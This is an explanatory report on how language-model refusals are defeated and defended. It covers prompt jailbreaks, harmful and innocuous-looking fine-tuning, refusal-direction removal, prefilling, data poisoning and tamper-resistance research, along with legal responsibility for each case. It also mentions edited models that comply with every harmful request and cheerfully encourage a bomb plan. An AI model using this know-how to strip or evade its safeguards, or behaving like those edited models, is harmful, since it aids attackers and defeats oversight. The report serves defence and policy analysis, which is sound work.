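If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success against one model and 5.7% against another, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first and about 12 on the second. If the provider suspends an account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance is about 13% against the first model and 44% against the second, so account monitoring helps most where the other safeguards are good. It helps less against people who open several accounts, and hardly at all against somebody who has a prompt that works the first time.

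Repair is the only defence that deals with a prompt already in circulation. Providers need to hear about each other's failures because, as NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev warns, attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon use it on others. A repair also has to reach the next release, and *Security Stress Test* showed that no repair had done so in DeepSeek's case.

### Vassilev's proof that some prompt will always work

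Vassilev (2025), also lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. The argument adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent, fixed set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

Let Π be a company's policy on what to block, and C a checker that enforces it. C(T, p) = 1 means that p is a proof of the statement T and that the checker can verify it. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T, concerning the prompts that Π forbids, for which

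C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

Vassilev concludes from this that any policy will let through at least one harmful prompt. A second version of the theorem covers real models, which limit the length of prompts, but even then nobody could test every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens, and Che and colleagues note that strings of this length vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe.

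The conclusion goes further than the theorem. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of the shortest program that could produce a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter could block the prompt without proving that statement. No prompt can defeat a policy of refusing everything, so the claim also needs a further argument about systems that have to remain useful. The claim is very probably true of those systems, but the better evidence for it is that testers keep breaking them.

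Even if one accepts the whole argument, it leaves most practical questions open:

- **How hard the search is.** The proof gives attackers no way to find a working prompt, as Vassilev points out. A prompt that exists but takes years to find is a much smaller problem than one that costs $58.
- **Missing knowledge.** The argument applies to systems that contain the forbidden information. It doesn't show that a prompt can extract something the model never learned.
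- **Other defences.** Suspending an account or repairing a filter doesn't depend on recognising every harmful prompt in advance.
- **Altered weights.** The analysis covers attacks through the prompt only, so it has no bearing on whether a model can resist an edit like Emil's.

According to NIST, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new harmful prompts, updating the guardrails in response, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when a prompt gets through. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have.

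Some evidence suggests that companies can do this. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers broke every system they tried, but that the time they needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Differences in general capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance, so a provider can't expect a more capable model to be safer without work on its safeguards. Needing seven hours would deter somebody acting on impulse, but not a state or a determined criminal group.

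### Fine-tuning services

Carlos and Dina changed the weights, θ, through a service the provider runs, so the provider can step in before training, during training, before the finished version goes live, and each time the customer uses it.

Screening the training data comes first and takes few resources. It would probably have stopped Carlos unless he had diluted or disguised his harmful examples, and better screening might have caught some of the disguised ones.

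No improvement in screening for harmful content would catch Dina, because her file doesn't contain any. In the notation used so far, training turns θ and the data D into new weights,

θ′ = Train(θ, D)

and a screen examines only D. The danger lies in how θ′ behaves, which depends on the original model and the training method as well as on the data. The same harmless file can ruin one model's refusals and leave another's nearly intact. Lowering the screen's threshold doesn't help either. It would reject more ordinary customers, and Dina's examples might still look more innocent than theirs.

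The provider should therefore test θ′ itself before the customer can use it. A small test can be enough. Suppose the original model answers 5% of harmful requests, and the provider wants to catch any version that answers 15% or more. It draws 100 requests at random from a large private collection and holds back any version that answers ten or more. A version no worse than the original would fail this test at most about 3% of the time, while one that answers 15% would fail about 94% of the time. The judge has to read whole replies, as in an investigation.

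Such a test catches Carlos, Dina and the travel company because it doesn't depend on intent. It can still miss a version that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, which is one reason to keep the filters outside the model. The customer's training changes θ but not g, so a filter will treat a harmful answer from Carlos's version the same as one from the original. A disguised answer may still get through, so Timm and colleagues recommend that providers also monitor the model's private reasoning and internal signals, which may reveal that it is complying even when the filter can't read the reply.

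*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes two further kinds of defence. A provider can add safety examples or other corrections during the customer's training, or repair the model's refusals afterwards. Both require the provider to control the training, so they suit a fine-tuning service but are useless against somebody with a downloaded copy.

Limiting who may fine-tune reduces the number of attackers, and OpenAI has restricted access considerably. The limits also shut out honest customers, and they don't prevent accidents, because a customer like the travel company would pass any check of its identity and purpose.

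A company that trains on other people's data, like the software company in Farah's case, needs different defences. It can choose its sources carefully, limit how much any one contributor supplies, and keep a copy of the model from before the training so that it can go back. It should also compare refusals before and after training, as a fine-tuning provider should. Searching the data for harmful text is worthwhile but has the same gap as in Dina's case.

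### Training open-weight models to resist tampering

Any protection for an open-weight model has to be in the file that people download. Developers have tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning that they still work after someone changes the weights.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort 15 such defences by their aim. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make the training ruin its general abilities, so that the attacker ends up with something useless. Many of them fit one formula, in which the developer trains the model to keep this sum small:

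L = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

L_align measures how far the current model falls short of being safe and useful. θ′ is the weights after an attack that the developer simulates, R is a penalty for how badly that version turns out, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The difficulty with θ′ is that the developer has to choose the simulated attack before release, and the attacker can then train for longer than the simulation did.

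Zloczower and colleagues tested this with six defences on four open-weight models, under three training settings. In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful after the attack than before it. Scores on StrongREJECT, which run from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B, under the most aggressive setting, all six protected versions scored within 0.013 of the unprotected model after the attack.

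One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout. Several other runs were partial successes, because the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. These results fit well with the researchers' conclusion that most defences delay an attack more than they prevent it.

Hossain and colleagues found much the same with a wider range of attacks. They tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They also cite a review that found developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred at best. A developer should therefore not rely on its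 own test of its defence.

#### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Developers can try to protect the unlearning of hazardous knowledge as well as refusals. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B, targeting hazardous biology, and measured the knowledge that remained with a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%. The table gives four of the methods.

| Method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
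|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering brought seven of the eight methods back to between 57% and 71%. The best methods failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning, which is probably far too little training to teach a model a subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. TAR is the exception in the table, but the TAR model had trouble producing fluent text, so it is of little use.

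Unlearning did much better against prompt attacks, none of which got any of the eight unlearned models above 39%. A company that hosts its model and keeps the weights private could reasonably use these methods as one more layer of defence, though they would fail on a model whose weights it released.

#### Attacks that involve no training

A defence against fine-tuning may have no effect on an attacker who doesn't fine-tune. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested refusal-direction removal and prefilling on protected open-weight models. The attack success rate rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence and the test.

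Kuo and colleagues, in what appears to be a fuller account of the same work, report separate results for two defences on Llama-3.1-8B. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Refusal-direction removal does not trigger that damage, and it got harmful answers to 96% of AdvBench's requests, compared with 97% on the unprotected model. TAR, used here to protect refusals, reduced the rate to 62%. On BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, TAR reduced it from 85% to 26%.

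In these figures, a request counts as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the edit succeeded. An attacker who publishes a model, as Emil did, normally publishes one variant. A single variant the researchers had picked in advance succeeded on 84% of AdvBench's requests against SEAM and 30% against TAR. SEAM still clearly fails, but TAR looks more useful than the headline range suggests.

Kuo and colleagues also tried including the edit in the defensive training, which lowered the success rates of the two attacks, alone and combined, by 10% to 20%. But the developer again has to guess which attack to prepare for.

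### What defenders can say in reply

Defenders of tamper resistance can argue that it makes attacks more expensive even if it can be broken, and the delays that Zloczower's group measured support them. But this argument is much stronger for hosted models than for open ones, because once one person has paid to remove an open model's protection, others can download the result. If the removal cost $10,000 and 1,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would come to $10 each. With a hosted model, the provider can block a prompt that took $10,000 to find, and the next attacker has to start again.

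A second reply is that most people who misuse a model will never alter it. The evidence for the defences is more favourable in this case. When Kuo's group asked plain harmful questions from BeaverTails, the unprotected Llama gave harmful answers 13% of the time, the version with SEAM 2% and the version with TAR 5%. The benefit isn't guaranteed, because on HarmBench TAR did worse than no protection, with 29% against 7%. It also lasts only while an edited copy is harder to find than the official one.

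The best defence is to leave dangerous material out of pre-training, so that the model does not learn it. An attacker would then have to find the material, check that it is correct and train the model on it, which takes some of the expertise the attacker wanted from the model. Refusal training is easier to undo because the knowledge is still in the model, and the attacker only has to stop the model from refusing.

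In the safety-gap example, the same attack got useful help on 76% of dangerous tasks from the large model and 9.5% from the small one. Leaving material about such tasks out of the training data can bring a large model closer to the small model's rate. Hossain and colleagues call such methods ignorance-based and treat them as an alternative to protecting refusals.

Leaving material out of the training data has limits too. Much of what helps an attacker in biology or computing also helps doctors and programmers, so strict filtering makes the model worse at legitimate work. A capable model may be able to infer some of the missing facts from general principles, and it can read them in a document or web page that the user supplies. The developer also has to decide what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training, whereas it can add refusals at the end.

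### Testing an altered copy, or keeping the weights

Before releasing weights, a developer should attack a private copy of the model as an attacker would and measure what the altered copy can do. The test should include edits as well as fine-tuning, since a defence can do well against one and fail against the other. Che and colleagues note that Meta's safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly included no tampering. Such tests would have been a far better guide to the risk than the official version's refusal rate, because anyone could change that version once it was released.

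Fine-tuning attacks are also useful for testing hosted models. Che and colleagues found that these attacks usually recovered more capability than the best prompt attacks did, so they give a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might achieve. For a similar reason, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. It scored 69.8% on the DNA-screening task that the public version refuses entirely.

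If the altered copy is too dangerous, the developer can withhold the weights. This reliably prevents outsiders from editing the model, as long as nobody steals the file. It also takes away what people value in open models, such as being able to run them privately, adapt them and study how they work. The security company F5 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Even if one developer withholds its weights, somebody else may release a comparable model within a few months. That delay is still somewhat useful if people use it to patch software or prepare in other ways. A developer that has kept its weights can also repair its own model afterwards.

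### The defences by class

Defending against changes to the system instructions, the filter or the program that runs a hosted model requires ordinary computer security, because the attacker must first get into somebody's account or server. The other rows follow the six cases. Every test needs repeating when the model or its safeguards change, and SecureBio now reruns its own tests regularly because refusals can shift after release.

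| Class | First defence | Fallback | Test that shows whether it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt jailbreak of a hosted model (Ana) | Safety training, with filters on prompts and replies | Account monitoring and quick repair | Attack each layer with the others switched off, and count the harmless requests that the service blocks |
| Harmful examples sent to a fine-tuning service (Carlos) | Screening of the training data | A refusal test of the finished version, and filters outside the model | Submit open and disguised harmful sets, and see whether any resulting version reaches a customer |
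| Harmless examples chosen to break refusals (Dina) | A refusal test of the finished version | Filters outside the model, and limits on who may fine-tune | Train on known harmless sets that weaken refusals, and see whether the refusal test stops the result |
| Edited open-weight model (Emil) | Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training, or withholding the weights | Training to resist tampering | Alter a private copy by several methods before release, and measure what it can do |
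| Accidental loss of refusals (the travel company) | A refusal test before and after fine-tuning | A return to the earlier version, or more safety training | Give both versions the same harmful requests and have a judge read the whole replies |
| Data poisoning (Farah) | Careful choice of sources, with a limit on each contributor | A saved version from before the training | Retrain without the suspect data and compare refusals |
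| Changed instructions, filter or server program | Strict limits on who can change them | Alerts, and a saved copy of the correct settings | Make an unannounced change and time how long it takes somebody to notice |

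## Deciding who is responsible under law and platform rules

A sensible way to start assigning responsibility is to ask who could have used a defence to prevent the harm. A case can involve five parties: the developer who trained the original model, the person who altered it, the host that stores the altered copy for download, the seller who runs it and charges for access, and the user who makes the harmful request.

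One party often has several of these roles. In Ana's case, a single company developed the model, runs it and sells access to it, so it had nearly every means of prevention. In Emil's case, the roles are separate. Suppose he published his model on a hosting site, Ben and a company each downloaded it there, and the company now sells access to it.

| Party | What they could have done | What they can't do now |
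|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Leave dangerous material out of the training data, test an altered copy before release, or withhold the weights | Recall copies |
| Emil | Keep the altered model to himself | Recall copies |
| Host | Remove the model, restrict downloads, or suspend Emil's account | See what people ask the model, or delete their copies |
| Seller | Filter requests and replies, check customers' identities, or suspend accounts | Affect people who run their own copies |
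| Ben | Not ask, or not act on the answer | Undo harm he has already done |

Being able to prevent a harm doesn't make someone legally responsible for it. A court will also consider what the person knew and intended, and whether any law covers the act, which depends largely on the law's wording.

### Rules by method, product and outcome

A rule based on method forbids a way of doing something, such as breaking into a computer. A rule based on product forbids making or supplying a certain kind of tool. A rule based on outcome forbids harmful use, whatever the tool.

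Computer-misuse law is the obvious example of a rule based on method, but it fits the removal of refusals badly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they get information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. Ana had permission to use the chatbot, so a prosecutor would have to argue that a refusal puts part of the computer off limits. The Court left open whether limits that exist only in a contract or policy count. Emil edited a file on his own machine, so he accessed nothing without permission.

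US anti-circumvention law is no easier to apply. Section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It is unsettled whether anyone owns copyright in a model's weights, and Emil already had full access to them. A refusal controls what the model writes, not access to the weights. In 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against an exemption for researchers who test AI models, largely because it thought their difficulties came from the platforms' control over accounts rather than from section 1201.

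Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers products as well as hacking. Section 3A, in force since 2008, makes it an offence to supply an article, including a program or data, if the supplier intends it for use in a computer crime or believes somebody is likely to use it for one. An edited model is data, so the section could cover Emil. But the prosecution would have to prove what he intended or believed, which is difficult with a general model that most people may use for something else. A British bill introduced in February 2025 took a similar approach to AI tools made or adapted to create child abuse images. The purpose of such a tool is easier to prove because it has hardly any innocent use.

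The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, is also mainly a rule by product. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the policy researcher Philip Haynes describes the 2026 amendment that introduced the ban and also restricted AI-made child abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers particular kinds of output, so it doesn't apply to requests for hacking help like Ana's and Ben's.

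In the US, the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The main offence depends on publication, so it does not cover someone who supplies an undressing app but publishes no images.

| Type of rule | Example and status | Whom it reaches most easily | Main weakness |
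|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in force | People who break into somebody else's system | It misses edits to a person's own copy |
| Product | Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, in force; EU nudification ban, applied since 2 December 2026 | Makers and sellers | Somebody has to decide what a general tool is for |
| Outcome | Take It Down Act, in force | The person who does the harm | It applies after the harm, and often leaves out whoever supplied the tool |

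Computer-misuse law can work as a rule by outcome or a rule by method. If Ben breaks into a company's network, the law applies to him whether he learned the steps from Emil's model or from a book, so it is in effect a rule by outcome. Applying the same law to Ana's prompt would make it a doubtful rule by method.

Rules based on outcomes are the fairest to honest users of a general-purpose model, although they give suppliers little reason to take care. This weakness may be acceptable when the likely harm is a small fraud, but punishing the user afterwards is a poor remedy for an attack that kills many people.

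### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly one that can do a wide range of tasks. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), but the duties for model providers already apply. They include documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

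Emil would have these duties if the law treated him as the provider of his edited model. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as the provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of operations that training takes.

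Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights, N, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. If the original training used T tokens, the modification used t, and k is a constant, the criterion is

kNt / kNT = t / T > 1/3

Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need to train on more than five trillion to cross the threshold. If Dina fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples of 300 tokens each and goes through them five times, she uses 1.5 million tokens, about a three-millionth of the threshold. Emil did no training, so his training compute is arguably zero.

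If modifiers can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Dina's training takes about 7 × 10^16 operations, less than 1/400,000 of the lower threshold. Removing refusals by any of the methods in the six cases therefore falls far below the compute criterion.

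The criterion is only indicative, though, and the underlying test includes systemic risk. A regulator could argue that an edit which makes a dangerous model answer everything greatly changes its systemic risk, however little computing the edit took. Emil could reply that the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and that his edit added none. He could cite the Commission, which does not let developers escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to their safeguards, because it considers that the risk is still there. By the same reasoning, removing safeguards arguably doesn't create a new risk in the Act's sense.

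The European Commission's *General FAQ* also favours Emil. According to the FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission also expects that its approach may change as the technology does.

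Emil may also be outside the Act because a provider has to supply the model in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free, and a hobbyist could deny doing that. The hosting site isn't the provider either, since the Commission treats whoever develops and uploads a model as its provider.

The Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect systemic risk. But removing refusals is cheap, common and easy to foresee. By the same reasoning, the developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk should account for this when assessing the original model, even though it can't control Emil's copy.

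A developer can also set limits in its licence, though it can forbid Ben's use more easily than Emil's edit. The Commission accepts open-source licences with proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety. A licence that forbade modification would not count as open-source under the Act, so the developer would lose the exemptions available to open models without systemic risk.

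### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face, a platform where people publish and download AI models, hosted over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reports that in July more than 6,500 models there had tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. A tagged model may still refuse some requests. In one uploader's own tests, an edited model refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

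Hugging Face's policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. It also prohibits content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model without refusals may generate such code when a user asks, but the person who edited the model may have had another purpose. In early October, Hugging Face removed an edited version of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The edited version's name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other edited models on the site, and that other people's models were openly marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed that model and left the others.

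A policy that judges models by their purpose can treat identical files differently. If Emil uploaded the same file twice, once with a plain description and once as a tool for breaking into networks, the policy would clearly cover only the second copy, although both could do the same damage. Uploaders can learn to keep their descriptions vague. GitHub's policy *Synthetic media and AI tools* partly avoids this problem by considering how somebody has configured a project as well as how they market it. It covers child abuse material, extremist propaganda and sexual images made without consent.

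Hugging Face has one rule about what a model could do. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as a duty of Australian users, so it may not apply to Emil. If it does, he would have trouble showing that he had complied, because he removed the part of the model that declined such requests. ConductAtlas also notes that Hugging Face can moderate models case by case, even if they fall outside its listed categories. Hugging Face can therefore remove Emil's model, but he can't clearly predict from the policy whether it will.

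The law puts limited pressure on hosts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for what its users store unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to act promptly. A complaint about Emil's model would achieve little under this rule unless another law made the model itself illegal. In the US, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many claims over information that others provide. It is unsettled whether that protection covers a model's weights or the text the model later generates.

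Hosts have more control when they also run the tools, as Hugging Face does on pages it calls Spaces. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of the nine most popular image tools undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. A platform that runs an app can filter each request, which makes it harder to argue that the platform only stores other people's files.

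### Companies that sell access

Some companies sell models without refusals as a hosted service, so customers don't have to buy the hardware or edit a model themselves. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports on Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto that released an edited version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026. *RouterPlex prices five abliterated routes* (2026) describes another company that charges for access to five such models.

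商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that Abliteration's models do not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. Sellers can therefore choose which refusals to keep, so they can't claim that a model without refusals is beyond their control. SC Media's *Abliteration AI launches service for uncensored AI models* adds that customers can set their own guardrails through a moderation layer, but that the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

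According to the company's site, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, its intended customers include security testers, researchers and defence contractors, and it retains no data by default. These customers have good reasons to keep their requests private. But if one of them commits a crime with the model's help, the company may have no record of the input, and an investigator would have to rely on whatever the customer saved.

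No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into a model, and 商傳媒 notes that the government's voluntary pre-release checks don't cover open-source models. At a White House summit in late September, leading AI companies signed a pledge to police themselves, which President Trump reportedly called "morally binding". Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that fears about open-weight models have at least as much to do with competition as with safety. The companies that warn about these models sell rival products, but that doesn't show that the danger is small. Congress or an agency could still act against a US seller, as the government did with its June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5, but could not restrict Ben's copy in the same way.

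Sellers in the EU may soon face civil claims. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so the directive is more likely to cover a seller than Emil. Courts will have to decide whether removing refusals is a substantial modification, and whether a model that does what its user asks is defective.

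### The argument over models without refusals

One argument for allowing these models is that they are useful for security work. Abliteration's co-founder, Devon, told SC Media that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help catch criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

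Abliteration also appeals to developers who think that mainstream models refuse too many requests. Their complaint has some basis, since the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June dispute flags harmless coding requests more often. A programmer whose work keeps triggering the filter has an honest reason to look for another model.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that automatically removes refusals, compares a language model to a search engine and objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what it may answer. He told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, their advantage will become permanent.

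Critics mainly worry about how many people can now get dangerous help. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warned that capabilities nearly as good as the best were available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that a US company is selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Wright points out in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (2026) that the company introduced a cheaper version in October, while websites around the world were hurrying to fix two serious flaws in the programming language PHP.

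Hunter sees legitimate uses but also worries about how these models respond. In a demonstration, he saw some cheerfully encourage a plan to build a bomb, and such encouragement could push an isolated person further towards violence. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert quoted by SC Media, compares the models to "sociopaths".

Nobody has good figures on how much harm models with their refusals removed cause, because people run them privately. NPR found only scattered cases, such as someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made the method possible, told Transformer that he felt "a bit torn".

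The security argument is a good reason to give access to people whose identity and work a seller has checked, but a weak reason to give it to anybody who can pay. Weidmann's argument is strongest for people who run a model on their own computer for their own purposes. A seller can't rely on it as much, because the seller chooses its customers and profits from what they do.

His side can also reply that removing a published model achieves little when anyone can repeat the edit. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees distributing such models to everyone as different. He is right about people who would never make the effort to remove the safeguards. The difference is greatest for the largest models, which most people can't run at home, so a seller of hosted access may add more risk than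 a site that only stores the file.

### Responsibility in the six cases

The assignments below are judgements about who should be held responsible in each case, and a court could reach a different result. They take into account who meant to defeat the refusals and who could have prevented the harm.

| Case | Main responsibility | Who else could have prevented it | Where the law is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
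| Ana | Ana | The provider | Whether getting past a refusal exceeds authorised access |
| Carlos | Carlos | The provider, by screening the data and testing the finished version | Whether Carlos or the provider counts as the modifier |
| Dina | Dina | The provider, by testing the finished version | The same, and how to prove her intent from harmless data |
| Emil | Emil for publishing the model, and Ben for any crime he commits with it | The developer before release, the host, and any seller | Whether Emil is a provider, and whether supplying a general model is an offence |
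| The travel company | The company | The provider of the original model or the fine-tuning service, by warning customers or testing | How much testing a careful company must do |
| Farah | Farah | The software company, by checking its sources and testing the assistant | Whether posting on a public forum can count as tampering with a computer |

Carlos and Dina chose the training data, but the provider ran the training and kept the weights. The Commission considers that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. A provider that sells fine-tuning may therefore keep its duties for the versions that customers create. That seems fair, since only the provider can test every version before anybody uses it.

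Farah's case is the closest of the six to an ordinary computer crime, because she set out to damage somebody else's system without permission. US law makes it an offence to knowingly transmit information and, by doing so, intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Damage includes impairing the integrity of a program. But Farah only posted messages on a forum that was open to her, and the company chose to collect them, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that she caused the damage through the company's own actions. The company is her victim, but if its assistant then helps somebody commit a crime, the company may also have to explain why it never tested the assistant's refusals.

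The travel company did not attack anyone, so its responsibility depends on how careful it was. A court considering negligence would ask what a reasonable company would have done, and the answer changes as more companies learn of the risk. In 2023, few businesses outside AI research could have known that training on ordinary correspondence might weaken refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model for public use at the end of 2026 and does not test its refusals afterwards will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.
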